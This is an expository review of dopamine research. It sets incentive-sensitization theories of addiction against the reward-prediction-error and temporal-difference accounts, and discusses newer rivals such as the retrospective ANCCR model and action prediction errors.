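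Some patients also crave levodopa itself and take far more than their prescribed dose, occasionally visiting several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. They don't necessarily like it more than other patients. In a brain-imaging study of such patients, the amount of dopamine that levodopa released was related to how compulsively they wanted it but not to how much they liked it. Craving can intensify just after a dose, when relief from withdrawal should be greatest.

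These patients are probably the best human evidence that dopamine drives wanting, because the compulsions appear with the drug and decline without it. They are weaker evidence for sensitization, because the drugs stimulate the receptors directly, which might be enough to produce an urge without any lasting change in the brain. Robinson and Berridge point out that levodopa releases more dopamine in patients with compulsions than in those without them. Sensitization could explain this, but so could a difference that existed before treatment.

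### Rival explanations

The main alternative is that addicted people take drugs to escape feeling bad. According to opponent-process theory, a drug's pleasant effect sets off an unpleasant counter-reaction, which grows stronger and lasts longer with repeated use. George Koob and colleagues link this reaction to corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a brain chemical involved in stress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but deny that this is the main problem in addiction, because people often relapse when they are not distressed. One study followed cocaine users for 28 days after they stopped and found no lasting mood disturbance.

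CRF may do more than signal distress. *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* reports that injecting CRF into rats' nucleus accumbens increased the bursts of lever pressing triggered by a sugar cue, much as amphetamine did, but did not change pressing at other times. In other experiments, rats sought out stimulation of CRF signals rather than avoiding it. Stress could therefore cause relapse by making cues more attractive, as well as by making people want relief.

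Habit is another possible explanation for drug use, but it only accounts for lapses that happen through inattention. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had automatically lit the cigarette when he finished his apple. People seeking drugs, however, often pay very close attention. They have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price, which requires new plans rather than a fixed routine.

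Many modern researchers define a habit as an action that continues after its outcome has lost its value. Robinson and Berridge object that strong wanting could also keep such an action going. Some habit theorists have added that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. If that quality is a strong motivation, their theory becomes much closer to the wanting-based explanation it was meant to replace.

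Other researchers emphasize damage to the frontal cortex, which weakens self-control. Robinson and Berridge have long accepted that this matters. A person with poor control but no unusual urges has little to resist, while a person with both problems is in particular danger. The two explanations are largely complementary, and the evidence does not rule out that withdrawal or habit also contributes. How much each contributes is harder to determine and may differ between people and drugs.

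### Whether the theory covers opioids

Most of the original evidence for sensitization came from stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine. Opioids are a harder case because they can produce intense pleasure and stopping them can cause severe withdrawal, two obvious explanations for addiction that don't involve incentive salience. Critics have also questioned whether dopamine matters much for opioid use. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it can.

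Two brain-imaging studies of long-term heroin users found that an opioid injection did not measurably raise dopamine in the striatum, though in one of them heroin still produced a euphoric high. This result supports the third premise, that pleasure doesn't depend on dopamine, but is a problem for the first. Robinson and Berridge reply that the participants had taken methadone only 24 hours earlier, so tolerance could have hidden a sensitized response. In two studies of people who were not dependent on opioids, an opioid did appear to release dopamine.

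The imaging method is also insensitive. In one calibration study, dopamine had to rise fivefold to reduce the tracer's binding by 10 percent. More sensitive measurements in animals show that morphine, heroin, fentanyl and several other opioids do increase dopamine in the accumbens.

Another objection is that damaging dopamine neurons or blocking dopamine receptors often reduces rats' cocaine use but hardly affects their opioid use. Many of the injuries were too small to be decisive. They destroyed 17 percent of the dopamine in one study and 50 to 70 percent in another, and rats can behave fairly normally until they have lost 80 to 90 percent. Larger injuries have reduced opioid use, and so has silencing dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. This reply is only partly convincing, because the same small injuries were enough to reduce cocaine use, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge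 that nobody fully understands the difference.

Opioids may sensitize the system. In rats, repeated doses of morphine make later doses release more dopamine, especially after some time without the drug. In one comparison, rats that could take fentanyl for five minutes in every half hour took less in total than rats with continuous access, but their motivation for it rose more and stayed higher. Similar experiments with heroin are harder to interpret because in some of them the rats with intermittent access took more of the drug, so their greater motivation could reflect greater withdrawal.

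The best evidence in people concerns cues. In heroin users, pictures of drugs produced more activity in the accumbens and related areas than pictures of appetizing food did, while in people who didn't use heroin, the food pictures produced more. The theory predicts this, but other theories also allow for strong responses to drug cues. Robinson and Berridge know of no experimental study that tests whether repeated opioid use sensitizes dopamine release in humans.

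Their "yes" is therefore reasonable for what opioids can do in animals, but more tentative for people. The theory is also hard to test in general, because it applies only to people who become compulsive users, and its defenders can always say that a user who stops easily was never sensitized. Better data could fix this if they included a measure of sensitization that doesn't depend on the person's drug use. Robinson and Berridge suggest one, the dopamine released in response to opioid cues, which they predict will be greater in persistently addicted people than in casual users.

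### How far wanting and liking come apart

In a double dissociation, one intervention changes only the first of two processes and another changes only the second. For wanting and liking, the first half is well supported. Raising dopamine makes rats and mice pursue sugar harder without increasing liking, and removing it abolishes the pursuit while leaving liking largely intact. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Diazepam made dopamine-depleted rats like a sweet taste more, even though they had stopped seeking food. But opioids in the hedonic hotspot of the accumbens increase both wanting and liking, so their effect doesn't separate the two.

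This evidence shows that wanting and liking are different processes, but not that they often diverge. Rolls notes that cases of divergence tend to involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. Most of the experiments described here are cases of this kind, since they used drugs, mutations or direct brain stimulation.

When researchers alter motivation by more natural means, wanting and liking tend to change together. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports that a bodily need for salt made rats both want and like it more, so that experiment could not separate the two. The woman outside the pizzeria was drawn to a slice and then enjoyed it. This is what usually happens, and it is probably a large part of why researchers thought wanting and liking were a single process.

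## Reward prediction error: dopamine as a teaching signal

Berridge and his colleagues divide reward into wanting, liking and learning. The most influential theory of dopamine is about learning. It holds that bursts and dips in dopamine neurons' firing represent reward prediction errors, and that these errors drive learning. Well before anyone found a matching signal in the brain, psychologists had concluded from animals' behaviour that learning depends on such errors.

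### Blocking

The psychologist Leon Kamin showed in rats that an animal does not always learn to connect a cue with a reward, even when the two often occur close together. Early theories had assumed that it would. In an example from Schultz, Dayan and Montague's *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), a light regularly comes on before food, and a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. The experimenter then turns on a sound together with the light, and the same food follows. Afterwards the rat still expects food when it sees the light, but shows no sign of expecting it when it hears the sound. Psychologists call this blocking, because what the rat learned about the light has blocked learning about the sound.

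The rat did not learn to connect the sound with food, even though food followed it every time. The light already predicted the food, so the sound added no information. Dudhabhate and Costa explain in their history of the subject that the rat does learn about the sound if the experimenter gives more food when introducing it. The rat seems to learn only when something about the outcome surprises it.

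In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule. After each trial, the prediction attached to each cue present changes by a fraction of the error, which is the reward that arrived minus the total reward those cues predicted. For example, the light might predict one unit of food and the sound none. If one unit arrives, the error is zero and neither prediction changes, as in blocking. If two units arrive, the error is 1 and both predictions rise. If no food arrives, the error is −1 and the light's prediction falls, which explains why animals gradually stop responding to a cue when the reward stops coming.

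The rule can't represent time within a trial, so it can't explain how an animal learns when to expect food. It also can't explain why Pavlov's dog salivated at a black square that had been followed by the metronome but never by food. Those trials included no reward, so under the rule the dog should not have learned to expect anything from the square.

### The temporal-difference error

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method that deals with both problems, temporal-difference learning. It computes an error at every step from one state to the next, rather than once per trial:

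δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- **s** is the state the learner is leaving, and **s′** is the state it is entering.
- **r** is the primary reward that arrives during the step.
- **V(s)** and **V(s′)** are the learned values of the two states.
- **γ** (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, each step of delay takes a tenth off a reward's value. If γ is 1, delay makes no difference.
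- **δ** (delta) is the reward prediction error.

In words, the error is what arrives, plus what the learner can now expect, minus what it expected before. The learner then uses the error to correct its estimate for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old V(s). The learning rate, α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects with each update.

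The formula for δ follows from the definition of value. The value of a state is the next reward, plus γ times the reward after that, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. Everything after the first term is γ times the value of the next state. If the learner's estimates are accurate, V(s) therefore equals r + γV(s′) on average, and δ is the difference between the two on a particular occasion.

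This lets the learner correct a prediction before it knows the final outcome. If the woman turns the corner and finds the pizzeria's sign unlit, V drops and δ is negative, although she would not have eaten for another ten minutes. The formula also explains the dog's response to the black square. When the metronome sounds, no food arrives and r is 0, but the metronome already has a high value, so δ is positive and the square gains value from the metronome.

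### A worked example

Suppose a cue always comes before a reward of 1. Let the learning rate α be 0.5 and the discount factor γ be 1. The cue appears at unpredictable times, so the learner's expectation just before it is 0. No further reward follows the first, so the value of the state after the reward is also 0.

Each trial then produces two errors. When the cue appears, no reward has arrived, so δ = 0 + V(cue) − 0 = V(cue). When the reward arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − V(cue).

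On the first trial, V(cue) is 0. The cue produces no error, and the reward produces an error of 1. The learner adds half of that error to V(cue), which becomes 0.5. On the second trial, the cue produces an error of 0.5, and so does the reward, because half of it is still unexpected. The learner adds half of the reward's error to V(cue), which rises to 0.75.

| Trial | V(cue) at the start | δ at the cue | δ at the time of the reward |
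|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, reward omitted | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The errors at the cue and at the reward add up to 1 on every rewarded trial. Learning moves the surprise from the reward to the cue, which remains surprising because the learner can't tell when it will appear. If an earlier cue began to predict this one reliably, the error would move to the earlier cue.

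When the reward fails to arrive after learning, the error is −1, and V(cue) falls to 0.5. Before learning, the same omission would have produced no error, because the learner did not yet expect a reward.

### Recordings from monkeys

Schultz had spent years recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys before he and his co-authors compared the results with this algorithm. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to receive a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired just after the light instead of after the juice.

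When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its background rate at the moment the juice would have arrived. This was more than a second after the light, and there was nothing for the monkey to see or hear at that moment, so the dip must have depended on an expectation of when the juice was due.

The table shows these patterns: a positive error when a reward is unexpected, an error at the cue but not at the reward once the animal has learned, and a negative error when the expected reward is missing. Schultz and colleagues report that each response occurred in 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons. The neurons responded similarly to a morsel of apple and to juice, but a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts.

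In a computer simulation of temporal-difference learning, the error moved from the reward to the earliest cue over repeated trials, much as the neurons' bursts had. The simulation kept track of time by relying on the assumption that each cue sets off a long series of internal signals, one for each time step, each with its own adjustable prediction. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this. The resemblance is therefore good evidence that dopamine neurons produce something like δ, but weaker evidence about how the brain calculates it.

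A follow-up experiment in the same laboratory tracked the change as monkeys learned. Two pictures appeared on a screen, and touching the lever below the correct one produced apple juice one second later. Each block of trials used a new pair of pictures, which the monkeys typically learned in about a dozen attempts. Half of the 66 neurons studied during learning responded to the juice early on, but only 8 did once the pictures were familiar. On the first two rewarded trials with new pictures, the juice raised the average firing rate to almost three times its background level, and this response shrank as the monkeys improved. When they chose wrongly, activity fell in 28 of 40 neurons.

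The experimenters also changed the time of the juice. When they delivered it half a second late, 9 of 14 neurons dipped at the usual time and 8 fired at the new time. When they delivered it half a second early, most of the neurons they tested fired at the early juice but did not dip at the usual time. A model that only counted the time since the cue would still predict juice at the usual time and produce a dip there. The early juice must have cancelled the prediction, so the neurons' input must include more than a timer.

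None of these experiments fully separated surprise from simple pairing, since a cue that came before juice usually also came before a surprise. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, separated them with blocking. Monkeys learned that one picture predicted juice and another predicted nothing. The experimenters then added a new picture to each and gave juice after both pairs. The two new pictures came before juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only after the pair with the previously unrewarded picture.

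When the new pictures later appeared alone, the monkeys typically licked in anticipation of juice after the one that had come with a surprise (the unblocked picture), but not after the other (the blocked picture). They had looked at both, so they hadn't simply failed to notice the blocked one. The neurons showed the same difference. Of 85 tested, 39 responded to the unblocked picture but not the blocked one, while none responded only to the blocked one. Another 16 responded to both, perhaps because the pictures resembled each other, and 30 responded to neither. These results are much harder to explain if dopamine neurons merely respond to anything that has accompanied a reward.

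Researchers have since found similar signals in other tasks and species and with other recording methods. In people, brain scans show activity in the ventral striatum that resembles a prediction error. Schultz thinks this activity probably reflects dopamine, because drugs that enhance dopamine's effects strengthen it and drugs that block those effects weaken it.

### Whose scale the error is on

A prediction error requires a common scale for different rewards, because the brain can't subtract an expected slice of pizza from an actual glass of juice. That scale might measure a physical property, such as volume or sugar content, or how much the reward is worth to the individual animal.

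*Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions* (Lak, Stauffer and Schultz, 2014) tested this with two monkeys and six pictures. Each picture predicted blackcurrant juice, a second juice or an even chance of either. The amount was either fixed at 0.45 millilitres or an even gamble between 0.3 and 0.6. The researchers used the monkeys' choices to work out how many millilitres of blackcurrant juice each picture was worth to each monkey. Both monkeys preferred blackcurrant to the second juice. One was indifferent to risk, while the other preferred to gamble.

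The researchers then showed the pictures one at a time and recorded from dopamine neurons. Pictures that a monkey valued less than average produced dips in firing, and those it valued more than average produced bursts. When a monkey valued two pictures equally, the researchers couldn't tell the neurons' responses to them apart, even if the pictures predicted different juices. Risk affected the responses only to the extent that it affected the monkey's choices.

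*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014) describes a second experiment, which kept the juice the same and varied only the amount. The researchers used choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts to measure how much an extra drop of juice was worth to each of two monkeys. An extra drop was worth most in the middle of the range and less at either end. The monkeys then saw cues for three gambles with even odds: 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres, 0.5 or 0.8, and 0.9 or 1.2. The larger outcome was always 0.15 millilitres above its gamble's average, so a signal that represented volume should have been the same each time. Instead, the dopamine response to 0.8 millilitres was about twice as strong as the responses to 0.4 and 1.2.

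The dips after the smaller outcomes did not reliably follow the same pattern. Stauffer and colleagues suggest this is because dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that their rate can't fall very far. It has much more room to rise, so the signal represents disappointments less precisely than pleasant surprises, at least in its firing rate.

These results support treating r as what an outcome is worth to the individual animal. But the researchers inferred that worth from choices and did not measure how much the monkeys enjoyed the juice.

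### Stimulating dopamine neurons to undo blocking

Recordings show that dopamine activity and learning occur together, but they can't show that one causes the other, as *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) points out. The activity might be a by-product of a calculation that some other part of the brain uses to learn. Older drug experiments couldn't settle the question because drugs act far too slowly to imitate a single burst of dopamine activity.

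Optogenetics made a better test possible. Researchers add a gene to a chosen type of neuron so that light makes those cells fire, then deliver flashes of light through a fine optical fibre in the brain. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues used this method in rats in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013). If a prediction error drives learning, making dopamine neurons fire when a fully expected reward arrives should produce learning that blocking would otherwise prevent.

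The rats first learned over two weeks that a sound meant they could get sugar water at a small port. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the sugar water stayed the same. Whenever a rat received sugar water on those days, the researchers stimulated its dopamine neurons with laser light for one second. One control group received the light at the same moments but lacked the gene that would make the neurons respond to it. A second control group had the gene but received the stimulation between trials.

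A day later, the researchers turned on the lamp alone, without sugar or stimulation. On the first trial, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar spent more time at the port than either control group. Rats stimulated between trials did not show this effect, so the timing of the dopamine mattered, not just the amount. The effect was brief, and the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant when averaged over all three test trials.

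A second set of experiments tested negative errors. When the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water or nothing, the control rats soon lost interest in the sound. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated when the sugar water was due kept going to the port more than the controls did, though less than before. Some of this difference remained the next day, when there was no stimulation, which is hard to explain as a momentary boost to motivation. It suggests that the stimulation had reduced what the rats learned from the missing reward.

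The stimulation might have worked by making the sugar seem better. In the formula, adding to r has the same immediate effect as adding directly to δ, since both make the error positive and raise the value of the cue. To distinguish these two possibilities, Steinberg and colleagues gave other rats two flavours of sugar water and stimulated their dopamine neurons while they drank one. The rats later drank as much of one flavour as the other, so the stimulation had apparently not made the paired drink more valuable.

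This result helps to rule out the alternative, but it also poses a small problem for the theory. The rats could taste the flavour while their dopamine neurons were firing, so one might expect the flavour to gain value, as the lamp did. Perhaps only events that come clearly before the burst of firing gain value from it.

Another possibility is that the stimulation was a separate reward, which the rats learned to associate with the lamp. Rats with the gene would poke their noses into a hole to receive the stimulation alone, so it was reinforcing. Steinberg and colleagues reply that separate predictions for sugar and stimulation are unlikely, because blocking shows that cues compete to predict a single total. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of theory the experiment was meant to test.

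Experiments in other animals add to the causal evidence. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw two pictures, one followed by juice and the other by juice plus stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the picture paired with stimulation, and their dopamine neurons began to respond to it more strongly. Silencing dopamine neurons has roughly the opposite effect, and animals learn to avoid places where it happens.

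Together, these experiments are strong evidence that a well-timed burst of dopamine can cause learning, but they don't show that all learning from rewards requires one. Researchers also dispute whether this learning consists of adding value to a cue, as the temporal-difference formula implies. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports evidence that it does not.

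### From predictions to actions

So far, δ has only corrected predictions. A rat in a maze also has to choose which way to turn, and a wrong turn may lead to a dead end only many steps later. The rat then has to work out which of its choices was the mistake. Computer scientists call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

Temporal-difference learning helps because it evaluates each step as it happens. Once the rat has learned roughly how valuable each position in the maze is, a wrong turn takes it to a less valuable one, and δ is immediately negative. A good turn produces a positive δ, even though the food is still several corridors away. The rat can therefore improve its policy by becoming more likely to repeat an action after a positive error and less likely to after a negative one. Schultz and colleagues proposed that dopamine both corrects predictions and changes the choice of actions.

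They also recognized that the error is limited because it is a single number. It shows whether things went better or worse than expected, but not what kind of reward was involved or which cue deserves the credit. An animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Dopamine can therefore be a useful teaching signal only in combination with other parts of the brain that keep track of what the reward was and what led to it.

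### Why the error is not reward, value or pleasure

By her twentieth visit, the woman knows exactly how good the pizza will be. When she bites into the slice, the primary reward (r) is as large as it was on her first visit, if she is equally hungry, but the prediction error (δ) is zero. The error occurred earlier, when she noticed the sign and had not yet received any primary reward. So r and δ can each occur without the other. They coincide only when nothing predicted the reward, as when the monkeys first received juice.

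It is easier to confuse δ with V. In the worked example, the error at the cue equals the cue's value because the learner expected nothing beforehand, so a neuron that fires at an unexpected cue could represent either. The two differ when an earlier event reliably predicts the cue, because the cue's value is still high but its appearance is no longer a surprise. Schultz reports that in such sequences dopamine neurons respond to the first cue and stop responding to the later one, which is the pattern expected of δ rather than V.

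In an experiment on mice, researchers altered the activity of dopamine neurons either when the mice saw a stimulus or when they received water. The dopamine signal reflected the predicted value of the mice's choice at the stimulus, and the prediction error when the water arrived. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that learning depended on the signal when the water arrived, not the one at the stimulus.

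The regular customer also shows why δ is not liking or felt pleasure. She can enjoy the slice as much as ever, even though it doesn't surprise her and, if the monkey recordings are a guide, produces no burst of dopamine. If she had expected the best pizza of her life and got one that was merely very good, she might enjoy every bite while the error was negative. Schultz lists pleasure and learning as separate functions of reward, and his first example of pleasure is enjoying a good meal.

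If the dopamine burst itself were the pleasure, people would stop enjoying their favourite meals as soon as they knew what to expect. This argument applies only to the bursts and dips. The neurons keep firing at their background rate during a predictable meal, and that firing could still contribute to pleasure. Surprise may also add to pleasure without being the same thing, and some brain-imaging studies have linked activity in the ventral striatum to people's ratings of pleasantness and momentary happiness.

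## Disputes over what dopamine encodes

The prediction-error theory holds that the error concerns reward, that it comes from comparing an outcome with an earlier forecast, and that dopamine neurons all broadcast roughly the same error. An experiment can count against one of these claims without counting against the others. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They add that dopamine mostly fits the theory in tasks that simple temporal-difference learning can solve, with discrepancies arising in tasks that it can't.

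### Errors about neutral events

Rats can learn that one cue follows another even when neither has been paired with food. Under the temporal-difference formula, this learning should produce no error, because there is no primary reward and neither cue has any value.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine while 14 rats experienced two pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D. Every cue triggered some dopamine release at first, and the responses shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine simply reflected novelty. But they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C. In a second group of rats, the researchers eventually reversed the order, so that B came before A. The response to B returned at once, although B was no longer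 new. In a third group, they swapped the pairings, so that D followed A, and again the response returned.

A defender of the standard theory might suppose that unfamiliar cues have a little value of their own, perhaps because they could turn out to matter. That would explain the first result, and possibly the second. The result with the exchanged partners is harder to explain this way, because B and D were equally familiar, so replacing one with the other shouldn't have made things better or worse than the rats expected.

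These recordings can't show what the dopamine did. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes an experiment on what rats learn from a dopamine burst. Rats first learned that a neutral cue, A, led to another neutral cue, X. The experimenters then presented a new cue, C, together with A, followed by X. Blocking should have prevented the rats from connecting C with X, so the experimenters stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons as X began. For comparison, they treated another cue, D, the same way but delivered the stimulation two or three minutes after X ended. Finally, they paired X with food.

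When the researchers later presented C alone, the stimulated rats spent more time at the food port than during D. The burst had apparently let them connect C with X, which now meant food. If the burst had also given C value, as the standard theory implies, the rats should have worked for C. But they pressed a lever that turned on C no more than one that turned on D, though they did press for X.

A failure to find an effect in eight rats is weak evidence on its own, so the researchers ran a second experiment for which the two accounts predicted opposite results. Rats that experience a pair of neutral cues too many times respond less to the first cue in the final test, perhaps because they come to treat the second cue differently when it follows the first. If a burst strengthens the connection between the cues, adding bursts to a normal number of pairings should also make the rats respond less,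 whereas if a burst adds value, they should respond more. The rats responded less, which supports the view that bursts strengthen the connection.

The same rats would press a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons, so bursts can reinforce an action. The experiments cast doubt only on the idea that a burst arriving between two events makes the earlier one valuable.

The standard theory can explain these results only if it drops the claim that the prediction error is about reward. Several groups have extended the theory with separate errors for different features of a reward, but Costa and colleagues point out that these versions still give dopamine no role in learning about events unrelated to reward or punishment. A more general version would apply the same subtraction, outcome minus prediction, to anything the animal can predict, including value. This change seems reasonable, but a dopamine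 burst would then no longer show that anything good has happened, even compared with what the animal expected.

### Errors about actions

Some dopamine neurons seem to respond to how predictable an animal's own actions are. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, a rear region important for this task.

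Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and it hardly responded to the reward. The response to the same turn shrank as the mice learned the task, so it was not simply a movement signal. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced the familiar sound with white noise. Rewards larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference to dopamine in the tail.

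This pattern fits an action prediction error, which is the action taken minus how strongly the situation predicted it. If a turn counts as 1 and the mouse's history with that sound predicts it at 0.9, the error is 0.1. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail during a choice made mice more likely to repeat that choice, while similar stimulation in the ventral striatum did not.

A signal like this would strengthen the woman's habit of turning in at the pizzeria regardless of how the pizza tasted. Because it doesn't depend on reward, it can't teach her which action is worth repeating. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, reward prediction errors first make the rewarded choice common, and action prediction errors then make it stable. The standard theory can accommodate this with little change, since it still holds in the ventral striatum, but it is no longer a theory of dopamine in general.

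### Looking back from a reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) make the more radical claim that dopamine does not report an error in predicting reward. They argue that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. An animal encounters countless sights and sounds, and predicting what follows each would take a lot of work. Rewards are much rarer, so it is easier to wait for one and then search memory for its cause.

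The forward (prospective) association between a cue and a reward can differ greatly from the backward (retrospective) one. Suppose a tone sounds 50 times, sugar follows it 10 times, and sugar never comes without the tone. The prospective association is weak, because only 20 percent of tones lead to sugar, but the retrospective association is perfect, because the tone came before every drop.

The model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. In outline, it works like this:

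1. When a reward arrives, the animal checks its memory for the cues that came shortly before.
2. It compares how often a cue precedes rewards with how often the cue would have been there by chance. A sound that is always playing precedes every reward but explains none of them.
3. It converts the backward association into a forecast using Bayes' rule: P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue). In the example, this is 1 × 10/50, or 20 percent.
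4. If the cue precedes rewards often enough, the animal adds "this cue causes reward" to its map of the world, and learns the delay between them separately.

In this model, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. Sugar is such an event from the start, and a tone becomes one once the animal has learned that it leads to sugar, so dopamine neurons come to respond to the tone. Simulations of the model also reproduce blocking and the effects of a reward's size and probability. The classic recordings therefore don't distinguish between the two theories.

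Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests of whether dopamine encodes a prediction error, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In one, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops, when the mice have no reason to expect any, but the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse. Drops that came after a longer wait also produced larger responses, whereas a prediction error should be larger when a reward comes sooner than expected.

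Another test used two cues in a row before the sugar. In temporal-difference learning, the first cue gains value from the error at the second. The researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the sugar arrived, which should have prevented the mice from learning about the first. Every mouse still learned the task and developed dopamine responses to the first cue.

These results are hard to reconcile with the usual versions of temporal-difference learning. But the formula doesn't define what counts as a state, and a theorist can divide an animal's experience into states in endless ways. Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every choice of states. They regard this as a weakness of temporal-difference learning, which is fair, but it also makes their tests weaker than they first appear.

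### Time between rewards

The retrospective model also predicts that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are less frequent. Step 3 multiplies the backward association by the ratio of rewards to cues, which makes sense only if both draw on the same stretch of past experience. The ratio changes continuously, but the backward association changes only when a reward arrives. If the stretch is an hour, rewards that come every minute produce 60 updates. Rewards that come every ten minutes produce only six, so each update has to be ten times as large.

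*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice learned in fewer trials when rewards were further apart. Thirsty mice were taught that a short tone came before sugar water. Mice with about 60 seconds between trials began licking in anticipation after an average of 94 trials, while mice with about 600 seconds between trials needed only 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. Both groups spent about the same total time in training before they learned, so having ten times as many trials in that time did not help the first group learn sooner.

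Mice that had 60-second gaps but only six trials a day still learned slowly, so the difference did not come from having fewer rewards a day or more nights of sleep per trial. In another group, sugar followed the tone only half the time, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. Those mice needed about 45 rewards to learn, half the usual number. The rule held for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds but did not hold for one-hour gaps, when the mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

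In temporal-difference learning, the learning rate α is a free parameter, so a theorist can make it proportional to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues tried this and got an approximate fit, although the modified model still needed more training time when trials were further apart. They call the change ad hoc, because the temporal-difference error updates values at every moment and nothing in the theory explains why the time since the last reward should matter. That criticism seems right, since the modification only describes a finding that the retrospective model predicted.

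Other theories also make timing central. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) proposes that animals learn according to how much a cue reveals about when to expect a reward. This is measured by dividing the reward rate the cue signals by the overall reward rate. When the end of a tone signalled that food was available again, longer periods of food between tones slowed rats' learning, even though they brought more rewards. This is hard to explain with any theory in which more pairings mean more learning. However, Burke and colleagues argue that theories based on such ratios can't explain why animals need half as many rewards to learn when half the rewards are omitted.

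Their experiment also tested the standard theory's account of missing rewards. In that theory, the dopamine response to a cue and the dip when the reward fails to come depend on the same learned value, so they should develop together. In the mice that received sugar half the time, responses to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dips emerged only after about 107.

Dips are harder to detect than bursts, which could account for some of the delay but probably not all of it, because the response to the tone had almost reached its final size before the dip reached half of its own. The retrospective model explains the delay by assuming that a missing reward means nothing to the animal until it has concluded that the cue causes the reward. Burke and colleagues accept that a temporal-difference model could also explain the delay if it learned the timing of a reward after learning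 to expect it. But the model would then lose the gradual movement of the error from reward to cue, which was one of the theory's most attractive features.

### The dispute over extra rewards

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply to the retrospective model in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice with odour A, which was followed by water 75 percent of the time, odour B, which was never followed by water, and empty trials with no odour or water. One group then received water without warning on most of the empty trials. Another group received the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

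The unannounced water reduced both the mice's licking and their dopamine response to odour A. When odour C announced the extra water, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell less. This difference is a problem for the retrospective model. Odour A came before exactly half of the rewards in both groups, so the backward association was the same, and the model predicts that licking and dopamine should have changed equally in both.

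Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference by what the mice expected just before odour A. When water might arrive at any moment, the time between trials also has value. If V is 0.7 once the odour appears and 0.1 just before it, the error is 0.6 (ignoring discounting). If unannounced water raises the earlier value to 0.3, the error falls to 0.4. When odour C comes before all the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing knows it still has to wait, so the earlier value rises less.

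This explanation depends on how the model represents the time between trials. A version with no states for that period predicted that neither group would change, and a version that assumed the mice timed everything perfectly predicted a fall in both. In the version that worked best, the mouse's degree of belief that the next trial is about to begin changes over time. Qian and colleagues supported this choice with the animals' licking, which stopped after odour B and slowly picked up again. They also trained small neural networks to predict value from only the sequence of odours and water, and the networks developed similar states without being designed to. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports further support from mice choosing between two options whose quality switched without warning. Models that updated beliefs about the hidden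 situation matched both the choices and the dopamine better than models that did not.

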